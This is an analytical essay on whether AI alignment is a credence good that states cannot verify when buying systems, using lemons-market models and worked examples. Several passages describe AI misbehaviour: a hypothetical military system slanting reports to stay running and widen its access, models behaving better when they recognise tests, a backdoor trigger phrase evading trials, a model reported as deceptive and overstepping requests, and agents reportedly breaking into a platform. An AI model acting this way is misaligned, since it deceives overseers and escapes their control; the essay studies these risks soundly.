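# Alignment as a credence good: what happens when the state buying an AI system cannot verify that it is aligned

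## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is a standard example, because an owner whose car runs again still does not know whether it needed the new part. The claim is that a state that buys or builds an advanced AI system likewise cannot tell whether the system is aligned, meaning whether it really pursues what its owner intends, and so will pay too little for alignment.

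Suppose two companies each offer a defence ministry an AI system for planning operations and supplying troops. The ministry runs both systems through a year of trials, and both follow every order, including orders to drop a plan halfway and to shut down. Then, in a crisis, communications fail, officers act on the system's advice because they have no time to check it, and the system has permissions it didn't have in the trials. The first company's system would keep following orders under these conditions, but the second's would start slanting its reports so that the officers keep it running and widen its access. The ministry has to choose before the crisis, when the two systems' trial results are identical. If the first company spent an extra year making its system trustworthy, those results give the ministry no reason to pay for that year, and if the second company bids lower, it wins the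 contract.

The difficulty in this invented case also arises outside AI. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares it with the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. Volkswagen programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and the cars gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on the road and working out how the cheating device functioned. A ministry cannot run an equivalent of the road test for the crisis, because it cannot responsibly give an AI system a real chance to seize control just to see what happens. It may also be unable to work out what goes on inside the system.

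### The terms

In this argument, an AI system is aligned if it really pursues what its principal (the person or body it works for) intends, including when nobody is watching and when it has newly acquired power. A driver who keeps to the speed limit on an empty road at night, and would still do so in a faster car, has something like this property. Apparent obedience is behaviour that looks aligned in every situation the buyer has observed, whatever the cause. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras and one who always keeps to the limit both show apparent obedience, so they look the same on camera.

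Karnofsky's essay describes two ways apparent obedience can mislead. The "Lance Armstrong problem" is named after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. A developer who trains a system to deceive less and then observes less deception cannot tell whether the system became more honest or better at judging when it would get caught. The "King Lear problem" concerns how a system will behave once it has power. Lear's daughters flattered him while he was deciding who would inherit, which was a poor guide to how they behaved once they ruled.

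Some people use the word alignment less strictly. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception, "Alignment as Fine-Tuning", on which a language model counts as aligned if its observable behaviour matches what its users or developers want. On that definition a buyer could check alignment by observing the model's behaviour, so alignment would not be a credence good. The argument needs the stricter sense, in which alignment also depends on what the buyer has not observed.

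The remaining terms come from economics. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines information asymmetry as a situation in which the parties to a joint action have different amounts of relevant information. For example, the seller of a house may know that the cellar floods every spring, while a buyer who views it in August does not. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (Zhang, 2025) identifies two problems as central to economists' work on information asymmetry.

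Adverse selection occurs when buyers cannot see quality that exists before the deal, and this skews which sellers stay in the market. The economist George Akerlof made used cars the famous example in 1970. The owner of a well-kept car cannot prove its condition, receives an offer suited to an average car, and decides not to sell, so the cars left for sale are worse than before. Moral hazard occurs when a seller reduces effort because the buyer cannot see it. A decorator, for example, skips the undercoat because the top coat will hide the omission. For a ministry buying an AI system, adverse selection would mean that careful developers stop selling to it, and moral hazard would mean that a developer quietly cuts its alignment work after signing the contract.

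In Akerlof's used-car story, the seller knows the quality of the car, but an AI developer may not know whether its own system is aligned. *Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses a designer who must decide how much discretion to give an AI, and what information to reveal to it, without knowing whether it is aligned. In a medical example, the designer knows that 40 per cent of a population needs treatment. A misaligned AI can escape detection by keeping its false reports consistent with that figure. Revealing more information would improve an aligned AI's recommendations but would also help a misaligned AI mislead the designer. The ministry may therefore know less than the developer about how much alignment work the developer did, while neither knows for certain what that work achieved.

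### How a state comes to be a buyer

The simplest way for a state to acquire an AI system is to buy it from a company that already sells to everyone else. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the Pentagon announced contracts with four leading AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The bill, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, is a fair example of how such a buyer learns about what it has bought. It would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behaviour, and to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Pentagon would know more than it does now, but the information would come from the sellers.

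A state can also commission a system. The ministry writes a specification, pays a developer to train a system to meet it, and may secure the right to send inspectors. The ministry then sees more of the process, but the inspectors still see mostly training records, test results and the developer's own explanation of both.

A state could also build its own system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which they describe as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A government laboratory would remove the company and its profit motive, but the information asymmetry would remain. A president or defence minister cannot inspect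 a neural network and has to rely on reports from engineers whose budgets, deadlines and careers depend on those reports. The leadership is still a buyer, since it funds the work and waits for results, and the laboratory is still the developer.

### The argument

Put together from its parts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Real alignment is worth something to the state.
2. The state cannot tell real alignment from apparent obedience, before or after use.
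3. Real alignment costs more to produce, in money or time.
4. What the state pays therefore cannot follow real alignment.
5. So developers supply too little of it, compared with what the state would pay for if it could see it.
6. Better evidence of alignment would correct this.

Critics dispute all six claims. The first three are about the world. The fourth is meant to follow from the second, and the fifth from the first four together with the assumption that developers respond to payment. The sixth is somewhat separate, because a person could accept the first five and still doubt that a state with good evidence would act on it.

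The bluntest statement of the first premise is in the Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), which likens a misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad, as likely to hurt its builders as their enemies. The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is milder. It calls the inner workings of the most advanced systems "poorly understood" and says the resulting unpredictability can make them challenging to use in defence. This concerns predictability more than alignment, but it still gives a military a selfish reason to care. Sources disagree about how much it should care. The US Department of War (2026), in its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, instructed its staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", which gives alignment some value but ranks it below speed. *Examining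 AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) offers a rival diagnosis. It treats safety as something available to all, and on that view a state might leave others to pay for it even if it could see exactly what it was buying.

The second premise has a strong and a weak form. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) holds the strong form, that it is generally infeasible to certify that a system is aligned across open-ended use. It draws on results by Agarwal (2026). For feed-forward neural networks, in which signals pass only from input to output, deciding whether a non-trivial alignment property holds for every possible input is NP-hard, which means that no known general method stays practical as the networks grow. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, which means that no procedure answers it correctly in every case. A finite number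 of observations also generally cannot certify such a property when the range of inputs is unbounded. The paper grants that particular restricted systems, or particular properties, may be easy to verify.

The weak form of the claim is only that today's buyers, with today's tests, cannot tell whether a system is aligned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the main reason, evaluation awareness: models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. The weak form may be enough for the argument, because a ministry that cannot verify alignment today has a problem even if nobody has proved that verification is impossible. Critics can answer that a ministry does not need certainty, and that a test is worth paying for even if it only slightly improves the ministry's estimate of how likely the system is to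 be aligned.

The second premise may become truer over time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models alignment as a stock, $\tau$, between 0 and 1, which decays in proportion to a "measurability gap", $\Delta m$, the distance between what an AI agent can measure and optimise and what a human can verify. Deliberate investment in safety counteracts this decay. Firms can close the gap cheaply by having AI check AI, but in the model the checker's errors correlate with those of the system it checks. Deployment then rises because verification seems cheaper, while real alignment falls.

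Whether alignment costs extra, as the third premise claims, also depends partly on how alignment is defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a potential trade-off between stronger safeguards and a system's performance or usefulness, and it finds that methods for verifying safety properties are rarely competitive on performance in practice. The Center for AI Policy denies that safety trades off against geopolitical power. On one conception described in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, aligning a system means improving its capacity to carry out the tasks its users give it. A developer would then do the work anyway to improve the product, so alignment would add no separate cost. The premise is most plausible for the part of alignment that customers don't notice, such as the extra year in the ministry's case, which changed nothing in the trials.

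The fourth and fifth steps have a worked-out counterpart for ordinary users in Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*. Two firms each choose between a reliable model and an unreliable one. The reliable one is slower and costs more to make. A firm can buy truthful certification of its quality, but only a fraction $\lambda$ of users can understand the certificate. If $v$ is the value of the added reliability to a user and $\ell$ is the nuisance of the slower service, the reliable model's average advantage in the eyes of the market is

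$$\Delta = \lambda v - \ell.$$

All users notice the delay, but only some can see the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $v = 10$, $\ell = 2$, and one user in ten can read the certificate. The perceived advantage is $1 - 2 = -1$, so the better model looks worse, although a user who chose it would actually gain 8 before counting its higher production cost. Zhang and colleagues show that under certain conditions there is a range of development costs for which both firms settle on the unreliable model, even though society would be better off with one reliable provider. They call this a quality trap and distinguish it from Akerlof's result, in which good and bad cars exist at the outset. The quality trap is closer to the decorator example. The firms choose how good to be, and they choose low quality because demand does not reward the effort.

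Critics of these two steps can point out that payment is only one influence on a developer. A developer could also keep doing alignment work that the customer cannot see because it fears penalties after a failure, wants to protect its reputation, or has staff who must live with the system themselves.

Experiments on users give some support to the hope in the sixth step. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulated a market that mixed high-quality AI systems with "lemons", some of which still scored well for accuracy in external tests, and varied how much users learned about each system. Full disclosure solved adverse selection, and even a simple badge could reduce harmful adoption if it reliably flagged the lemons. But a state racing a rival might buy a system even if a badge flagged it as a lemon.

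### What is old, what is new and what is reconstruction

The underlying economics is old and well tested. Akerlof's paper dates from 1970, and in 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni extended the problem to qualities that are hard to evaluate even after consumption. Decades of research on doctors, mechanics and other experts followed, and Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer surveyed it in 2006.

Researchers have only recently applied the idea of credence goods to people who use AI, and its application there is not settled. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 1,263 participants could not verify the quality of an algorithm advising them. In each of sixteen rounds, participants had sixty seconds to look at an image containing between 942 and 3,084 dots. They guessed the number of dots, saw the algorithm's estimate, and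 guessed again. The algorithm counted dots in three patches near the edges, where the dots were sparser, so its estimates were always too low.

The three economists later revised the paper as *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), dropping "credence good" from the title. The new version's results suggest why the label might not fit. Explaining to participants how the algorithm worked made them follow its advice less and did not improve their guesses of the number of dots. Showing them the correct number after each round did improve their guesses, so the advice is hard to judge only when nobody reveals that number. How far the analogy applies to a ministry probably depends on whether it could ever get comparable feedback, such as the correct answers for a crisis that has not happened yet.

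The application to states is largely a reconstruction, since no single text makes the whole argument for them. The first three premises each have published defenders, and the first two have some support in a government's own words, but the fourth, fifth and sixth extend models and experiments about ordinary users to states. Unlike those users, a state bargains over terms, can demand access that no consumer would get, and writes the law under which its suppliers work. In Zhang and colleagues' model, $\lambda$ is a share of a crowd of users, and an informed minority can keep a careful firm in business while everyone else chooses on speed and price. A ministry buying a system for its own use is a single buyer, so it has no such minority to rely on. Unless it employs people who can judge the evidence, and listens to them, nobody on the buying side rewards the careful firm.

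## Whether alignment fits the definition of a credence good

Even a ministry with good experts can reward only the qualities those experts can check, and goods differ in when, if ever, a buyer can check their quality. The economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods on this basis in 1970. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates his scheme with petrol, clothes and wine. Petrol is an ordinary good, because everyone knows what it is like and where to get it. Clothes are search goods, because a shopper has to inspect them but can do so before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it.

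Darby and Karni (1973) added the credence good to this scheme in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, attribute the buyer's difficulty with such goods to two causes. The seller knows better than the customer what service the customer needs, and it is cheaper for one firm to do both the diagnosis and the work. In car repair, for example, the mechanic who diagnoses the fault therefore also profits from fixing it.

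One product can have qualities of several kinds. A shopper sees the price of a bottle of wine in the shop, learns its taste at dinner, and may never find out whether the grower sprayed the grapes. The same is true of an AI system, so each of its qualities needs its own classification.

### Car repair and organic food

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter distinguish two senses in which economists use "credence good". In the first, which covers car repairs, buyers do not know what they need but observe how well off they are afterwards. In the second, which covers organic food and electricity from low-emission power stations, buyers know what they want but observe neither what they got nor the benefit from it. A lamp, for example, glows the same way whatever the source of its electricity.

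Alignment is closer to organic food than to car repair. A ministry testing two systems knows that it wants one that will keep to the ministry's intentions in a crisis, but it can't tell from the trials which system that is, or see any benefit from having it. In the model that Dulleck and colleagues use, a sufficient repair is worth $v$ to the customer and an insufficient one is worth nothing, so a car owner whose mechanic does too little finds out when the car won't start. The ministry gets no such signal, because a system that only appears obedient is worth $v$ every day until the crisis comes.

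The comparison with organic food is limited because a ministry could eventually notice a great deal of harm from a misaligned system, while a person who eats a falsely labelled apple may never notice any.

The car owner's problem applies to alignment because a buyer does not know how much alignment work a given system needs. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts, and cannot act on its forecasts, may need very little. One that routes all of a ministry's communications may need years of work, or more than anybody yet knows how to do. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car that needs only an adjustment to the motor. Replacing the whole engine would add nothing to the value of the repair, and the owner would not notice the difference. The ministry likewise relies on the developer to judge how much alignment work its system needs,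 and the developer also sells that work. If the careful company's extra year was more than the system needed, the ministry would not notice.

The developer's diagnosis may also be wrong, since developers, like users, do not understand the internal processes of the AI agents they deal with (*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, 2026). A mechanic who does too little knows he is cheating, but a developer can do too little in good faith, and then honesty alone would not correct the mistake.

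### What only insiders can check

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) divides hidden qualities differently. Its "credence attributes" are qualities that outsiders can identify only from trends across repeated observations. A single loan applicant cannot tell whether an AI system treats applicants fairly, but an organisation that collects thousands of the system's decisions might be able to. Its "Potemkin attributes" are qualities that outsiders cannot identify without inside information, such as whether a developer tested a system rigorously before releasing it.

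The work a developer puts into alignment is a Potemkin attribute, because an outsider sees the finished system but not the tests the developer abandoned halfway or the engineer's warning that nobody answered. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey with the everyday advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. A ministry can similarly demand training records and test logs, which would help show that the developer did the work it charged for, though not that the work succeeded.

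Alignment is harder to classify because the developer may not know whether its own system is aligned. A farmer knows whether the farm is organic, and an inspector with enough access can find out. An inspector with full access to an AI developer gets only the information the developer has, which may not show whether the system is aligned. The difficulty of classification appears in the examples Cihon and colleagues give. Their text counts safety and security against rare threats as a credence attribute, while their summary table lists a system's security as a Potemkin attribute. Both entries are defensible, because some weaknesses emerge from many users' reports and others are visible only to the developer, but neither covers a weakness that nobody has found.

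### Four cases

Suppose a developer reports that its system obeyed 990 of 1,000 shutdown orders on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. The score is a search quality because the ministry can read it before signing and, with access to the system, rerun the test. Zhang and colleagues count headline benchmark claims, price and rough speed among the things AI users can usually observe, and reliability among the things users may be unable to verify even after use. But the ministry cares about the score only as a sign of whether the system would shut down in a crisis, when no test is under way. It can read the score without learning this, just as a shopper can read the word "organic" on a packet without learning how the farm grew the food.

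Suppose the system, in its second month of service, refuses an order to redirect a fuel convoy. The ministry sees the refusal but not the reason for it. The system may have noticed that the new road was flooded, or that the order broke one of the ministry's own rules. Either way, refusing would serve the ministry's intentions. But the system may also have misread a map, or be protecting some plan of its own. Sometimes the ministry can find out the reason by sending someone to check the road. It then learns something about the system from the refusal, as a buyer learns about an experience good by using it.

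When the ministry cannot reconstruct the reason, it is like the patient in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* whose wisdom tooth hurts although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. The pain does not prove that the dentist was negligent. Good outcomes are just as ambiguous, since new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing. If the system had sent the convoy as ordered, it might have done so because it was aligned, because officers were watching, or because it gave no weight to the flooded road.

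A hidden loyalty is more difficult still. Imagine a system that serves the ministry faithfully until a message contains a particular phrase, and then starts working for somebody else. Collecting repeated observations helps only if the phrase turns up among them. Say that it appears at random in one request out of a million, and that the ministry would notice the betrayal immediately. A trial of 10,000 requests would then miss it with probability

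$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99.$$

The disloyal system would pass such a trial 99 times in 100 and a loyal one every time, so a pass leaves the ministry about as uncertain as before. If a hundred ministries using the same system pooled trials of this size, the chance that they all missed the phrase would fall to about 37 per cent. Pooling makes the loyalty more like a credence attribute in Cihon and colleagues' sense, which an organised group can detect even though one user cannot. It would not help against a non-random trigger, such as a code phrase that its author means to use once, or a war with one particular country.

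The origin of the loyalty also affects whether investigating people could reveal it. If an employee of the developer or a foreign intelligence service planted it, at least one person knows about it, and an investigation could in principle find that person. If it arose unintentionally during training, there is no such person to find.

The remaining case is a system that does what the ministry intends today, with narrow permissions, but may not once it has more power. The system may already be disposed to act differently with more power and only lack the opportunity. On the strict definition, it is then misaligned now, and the ministry is buying a hidden defect. Alternatively, the system may be aligned today and change later, perhaps because the developer retrains it or because it learns from its new position. In that case there is no hidden defect at the time of sale, but the ministry faces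 the risk that the system will become misaligned.

In both situations the ministry can widen the system's permissions one step at a time and watch how the system behaves at each step. Its conduct under the narrower permissions is therefore an experience quality, but the ministry cannot know how it will behave under the widest permissions until it has granted them.

### Whether misalignment shows itself in time

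The main objection to calling alignment a credence good is that misalignment becomes visible in use. Developers already notice AI systems evading safeguards, and the Senate bill that would make contractors report such behaviour presupposes that they can notice it. On this view, alignment is an experience good with slow feedback. A householder can judge a roof after a few winters, and the buyer of an AI system might need several years but would eventually learn whether it is aligned. For alignment to be an experience good, however, use would have to reveal it fully, since Dulleck and colleagues describe the quality of an experience good as unobservable before purchase and "perfectly observable" afterwards.

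The dot-counting experiment by Biermann and colleagues tests whether people learn an adviser's quality just by using it. For sixteen rounds, 324 participants received an algorithm's estimates without an explanation of its method or the correct answers. If the advice had been an experience good for them, they should have gradually noticed that the estimates were too low and relied on them less. But in every round, their revised guesses were on average closer to the algorithm's estimate than their first guesses. Some participants wrote afterwards that the algorithm undercounted, but another thought it overestimated. The group's revised guesses missed the true number by a factor of about 2.5 (geometric mean), compared with about 1.6 among participants who saw the correct number after each round.

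This is weaker evidence for the credence-good label than it first appears. In fourteen of the sixteen rounds, the algorithm's estimate was too low but still closer to the truth than the group's first guesses were on average, so moving towards it was often sensible. Doing so was clearly a mistake only for people whose first guess lay between the algorithm's estimate and the true number. The 2025 version of the paper discusses the credence-good interpretation only in an appendix, where Biermann and colleagues class algorithmic advice with organic food rather than car repair. They put little weight on the analysis because such results depend heavily on the task.

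Another part of the experiment is relevant to the system that gains power. A further 302 participants saw images in which the dots crowded towards the centre in half the rounds and were evenly spread in the rest. The algorithm worked the same way throughout, but its estimates were accurate only for the evenly spread dots. These participants received an explanation of the method and the correct answer every time, and they followed the advice more closely when it was good. Its success with the even images did not make them trust it more on the crowded ones. This supports the objection because it suggests that people can learn where an adviser is reliable if they get feedback from each setting, but a ministry that has used its system only with narrow permissions has feedback from just that setting.

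The feedback it does get is also lopsided, because only failure is visible. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes the same asymmetry in computer security. A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a given precaution is necessary, because a system that has been safe without it so far may still be broken into tomorrow. The teaching website tutor2u gives the example of a person who takes vitamin supplements, avoids the flu all winter, and cannot tell whether the pills worked. A ministry that paid for an extra year of alignment work and then had no trouble likewise cannot tell its finance department whether the work made a difference.

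Herley's argument is about certainty, but a buyer can act on less than certainty. Each year without an incident rules out the systems that would have misbehaved under that year's conditions, including most of the clumsy ones. It is much weaker evidence against a system that would misbehave only under conditions that did not arise that year.

Even a visible failure may come too late to help the buyer. Wine sellers have a reason to maintain quality because someone who buys a bad bottle loses only its price and chooses another producer next time. Biermann and colleagues point out that people cannot learn from experience when a decision occurs only once, or when its consequences are unclear or long delayed. The worst failures of a military AI system could be of this kind. If the system misleads its commanders during an invasion, the ministry may learn the truth only after losing the war or control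 of the system, and there may be no next purchase. Other states could still learn from the failure if the damage stayed within one country and somebody could establish what had happened.

The disagreement then depends largely on whether small failures of the same kind come before the large ones. If systems that would betray a ministry in a crisis also tend to fail in minor ways beforehand, a careful buyer gets a warning, and "experience good with slow feedback" is a fair description. The warning is less useful if developers train away each visible failure, since the failures that remain could be the ones nobody saw. It is less useful still if systems behave better when they recognise a test. Whether very capable systems typically fail in small ways first is an open question, and a state cannot settle it by watching weaker ones.

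### A verdict by component

No single class covers everything that a ministry wants to know about an AI system's alignment.

| What the ministry wants to know | When it can find out | Kind of quality |
|---|---|---|
| How the system scores on a benchmark for obedience | Before buying | Search |
| Whether it follows routine orders and stops when told to in ordinary conditions | After some months of use | Experience |
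| Why it refused an order | After an investigation, in some cases | Experience where the reason comes to light, otherwise credence |
| How much alignment work the developer did | When insiders open their records | Potemkin |
| How much alignment work the system needed | Perhaps never | Credence, in the car-repair sense |
| Whether it keeps to the ministry's intentions when unobserved, on a rare trigger or with much more power | Perhaps only when it fails | Credence, in the organic-food sense |

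On the strict definition, the last row determines whether alignment is a credence good, because a system that fails in that row is misaligned even if it passes in all the others.

Whether alignment is a credence good depends on what a buyer can find out, so the classification could change. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a patient with medical training may be able to judge whether a treatment is necessary, and so may not face a credence-good problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Nobody yet has the equivalent of a doctor's training for judging AI systems. A dependable way to read a system's aims from its internal workings would provide that, and would move much of the last row up to the first.

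## How hidden quality can drive careful developers out of the market

Until someone finds such a way to read a system's aims, a ministry has little reason to offer a careful developer more than a careless one. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explained how a shared price can drive sellers of better products out of the market, a process called adverse selection. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the paper probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. Markets where this happens are called lemons markets, after the American slang for a bad car.

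### A worked example

Suppose an aligned system is worth 100 to a ministry and costs a developer 80 to supply, while a system that only appears aligned is worth 40 and costs 30. Both are worth supplying, with a gain of 20 from the aligned system and 10 from the other. If the ministry could tell them apart, it would pay between 80 and 100 for the aligned system and between 30 and 40 for the other, so every developer could stay in business.

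Now suppose that the ministry cannot tell them apart and knows only the share $s$ of developers that are careful. A system from a developer picked at random is worth on average

$$100s + 40(1 - s) = 40 + 60s,$$

and the ministry will pay no more than that. A careful developer needs at least 80, so it stays only if $s$ is at least two thirds.

If half the developers are careful, the ministry pays at most 70. At that price, a careful developer would lose 10 on every system and a careless one would make 40, so the careful developers leave. Every system still on offer is then worth 40, and the price falls to 40.

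With ten developers, five of each kind and each able to supply one system, the possible gains from trade are $5 \times 20 + 5 \times 10 = 150$. After the careful developers leave, only 50 remains. The ministry then pays 40 for a system worth 40, so nobody is cheating it, but it has lost the chance to buy five better systems at a price that would have suited both sides. Akerlof likewise says that the cost of dishonest trade includes both the cheated customer's loss and the honest business that it drives away.

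The result depends on the numbers. If $c$ is the cost of an aligned system, $v_a$ its value, and $v_o$ the value of a merely obedient one, careful developers stay when

$$s \ge \frac{c - v_o}{v_a - v_o}.$$

If careful work brought the cost to only 60, a share of one third would be enough. If the merely obedient system carried such a risk of disaster that its average value was $-20$, the required share would rise to five sixths. A ministry that understood this risk would buy nothing after the careful developers left, so merely obedient systems take over the market only if they are still worth buying.

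A market in which most developers are careful can also be unstable. Suppose eight out of ten are careful, so the price is 88. A careful developer makes a profit of 8 and a careless one makes 58. If one careful developer drops its alignment work, the price falls to 82 once the ministry learns of the new share, and that developer makes 52 instead of 8. If another does the same, the price falls to 76, which is below the careful developers' cost of 80, and the remaining six leave. Akerlof's explanation is that good quality raises the average for all sellers, so the reward goes mainly to the group and very little of it to the seller who provided the quality.

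AI systems come in more than two grades, and with many grades a market can disappear. Akerlof imagines cars whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality and each buyer at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, who won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market and the rest are worth about 0.56 on average to a buyer. At any price, the cars on sale are worth on average only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

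The story fits AI awkwardly in one respect, because systems are expensive to train and cheap to copy. A developer that has already paid for the careful work would rather sell at 70 than not sell, and would stop doing that work only when it planned its next system. But Creane and Jeitschko (2012), in *Endogenous Entry in Markets with Unobserved Quality*, point out that the higher cost of a good product can also represent what the seller could earn with it elsewhere. Winemakers, for example, can sell their grapes to a merchant who checks them. On that reading, a careful developer offered 70 sells instead to commercial customers who will pay 80.

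### When the developer knows more than the ministry

Akerlof's seller has driven the car for years and knows how it runs. An AI developer is sometimes in the same position. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before even its own staff could use it, so it had test results long before any customer could have had them.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned an October launch but scrapped it over concerns its researchers raised in testing. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking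 with them first.

The episode is good evidence that developers hold private information. A ministry that had bought the model in October might have discovered some of these faults in its own trials, but it would have started without the researchers' findings. Adverse selection is possible under those conditions.

However, OpenAI cancelled a launch it had planned, whereas the owner of a lemon would have sold the car. OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation or avoiding liability, or it may have expected customers to notice the faults. We also can't infer from one public case how often developers release a system despite similar doubts, because outsiders hear about cancelled launches but rarely about worries that a manager overruled.

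### When neither side knows

OpenAI has also not known what its own systems were doing. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. If *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* is right that nobody can generally certify alignment across open-ended use, developers will not fully know whether their systems are aligned, however many tests they run.

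Akerlof notes that if buyers and sellers have the same estimates of each car's quality, trade goes on much as it would if everybody knew the quality. Suppose half of all systems turn out aligned by luck, and nobody can tell which, not even the developers. The ministry still pays 70. A developer with an aligned system has no reason to leave, because it doesn't know that its system is better than average. The market does not unravel as long as supplying a system costs less than 70.

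The developer does know how hard it worked, though. In the example, an extra 50 of effort raises a system's value from 40 to 100. But if the ministry cannot see the effort or its result, it pays the same price either way, and a developer that makes the effort is 50 poorer. Developers therefore skip the effort, and the ministry, expecting this, pays only 40, the value of a merely obedient system. Each sale then creates a gain of 10 when it could have created 20. This is moral hazard, and it can arise even if no developer knows whether its system is aligned.

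Economists usually recommend paying for results when effort is hidden. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard a miner works. The miner finds either $500 or $2,000 of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner takes it easy and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find gets the miner to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. The bonus works because the owner can see the gold. A ministry could promise a bonus for alignment too, but it might not learn whether the system was aligned until a crisis.

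The figure of 60 also assumes that the extra work succeeds. If the work only makes alignment more likely, it is worth its cost only when it raises the probability by at least $50/60$, or about 83 percentage points, which is a large increase to expect from present methods. But if an aligned system were worth 1,000 more than a merely obedient one, an increase of five percentage points would be enough. Whether developers do too little therefore depends on how bad the hidden failures would be and how well alignment work prevents them, both of which are uncertain.

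### The same dispute in computer security

Researchers have made a similar argument about computer security. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, used Akerlof's model to explain a common complaint among engineers that bad security products drive out good ones. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, apply the idea to antivirus software. A customer who can't tell whether a $20 program is better than a $10 one might as well buy the $10 one.

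Hidden quality was only part of Anderson's explanation for insecure software. The first company to capture a software market could earn so much that it made sense to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Better information about security would not have removed that incentive. AI developers racing each other to release may face a similar one.

Anderson and Moore also observe that security can be "even worse than a lemons market", because sometimes even the vendor does not know how secure its software is. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, thinks this is the normal situation and rejects the lemons model for security altogether. His example is a burglar alarm. The owner and the manufacturer can check that it beeps, but neither can check that it will keep burglars out, and hiring a burglar to try would reveal little about the next one. Grigg argues that people saw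 the buyer's ignorance and wrongly inferred that the seller knew more. A post on the blog Financial Cryptography (2006) shows the difference in a table, in which only the seller knows the quality of a used car, only the buyer knows the risk in an insurance contract, and neither knows the quality of security.

Customers who cannot judge security still spend billions on it each year. Grigg expects buyers and sellers to herd towards a common set of "best practices", which protect them from blame whether or not they improve security. His evidence is anecdotal, as he says, but a ministry could likewise spend generously on recognised alignment tests and standard assurances while nobody learns whether they work. The ministry in the worked example fails differently, by spending too little.

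### When the system behaves differently under inspection

The buyer of a used car can pay a mechanic to inspect it, and the car will run the same whether or not the mechanic is there. An AI system may behave better when it recognises a test. If it does, inspecting it can mislead both the developer and the ministry.

Rauba and colleagues treat the AI system itself as the party with hidden information. A supervisor may not see all the material the system is working from, cannot easily interpret the numbers that determine its behaviour, and often does not see its reasoning. If the system also has goals that conflict with the supervisor's, it can misrepresent what kind of system it is before it gets a task and hide what it does afterwards. On this view, adverse selection and moral hazard arise between the user and the product, in addition to any that arise between the buyer and the seller.

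The worked example shows how good an inspection would need to be. Suppose again that half the developers are careful, that aligned systems always pass, and that a fraction $f$ of merely obedient systems pass as well. The share of aligned systems among those that pass is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5f} = \frac{1}{1 + f}.$$

Careful developers need this share to be at least two thirds, so $f$ can be at most one half. An inspection that catches half of the merely obedient systems would keep the careful developers in the market. But if such systems usually recognise the inspection and nine out of ten pass, the price for a system that has passed rises only from 70 to just under 72, and the careful developers still leave.

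### One large buyer and a few sellers

Akerlof's buyers judge quality by the market average, but a ministry negotiating with four companies can study each one and estimate its quality separately. If the ministry has good reason to think one company is more careful than the others, that company's price no longer depends on the group's average quality.

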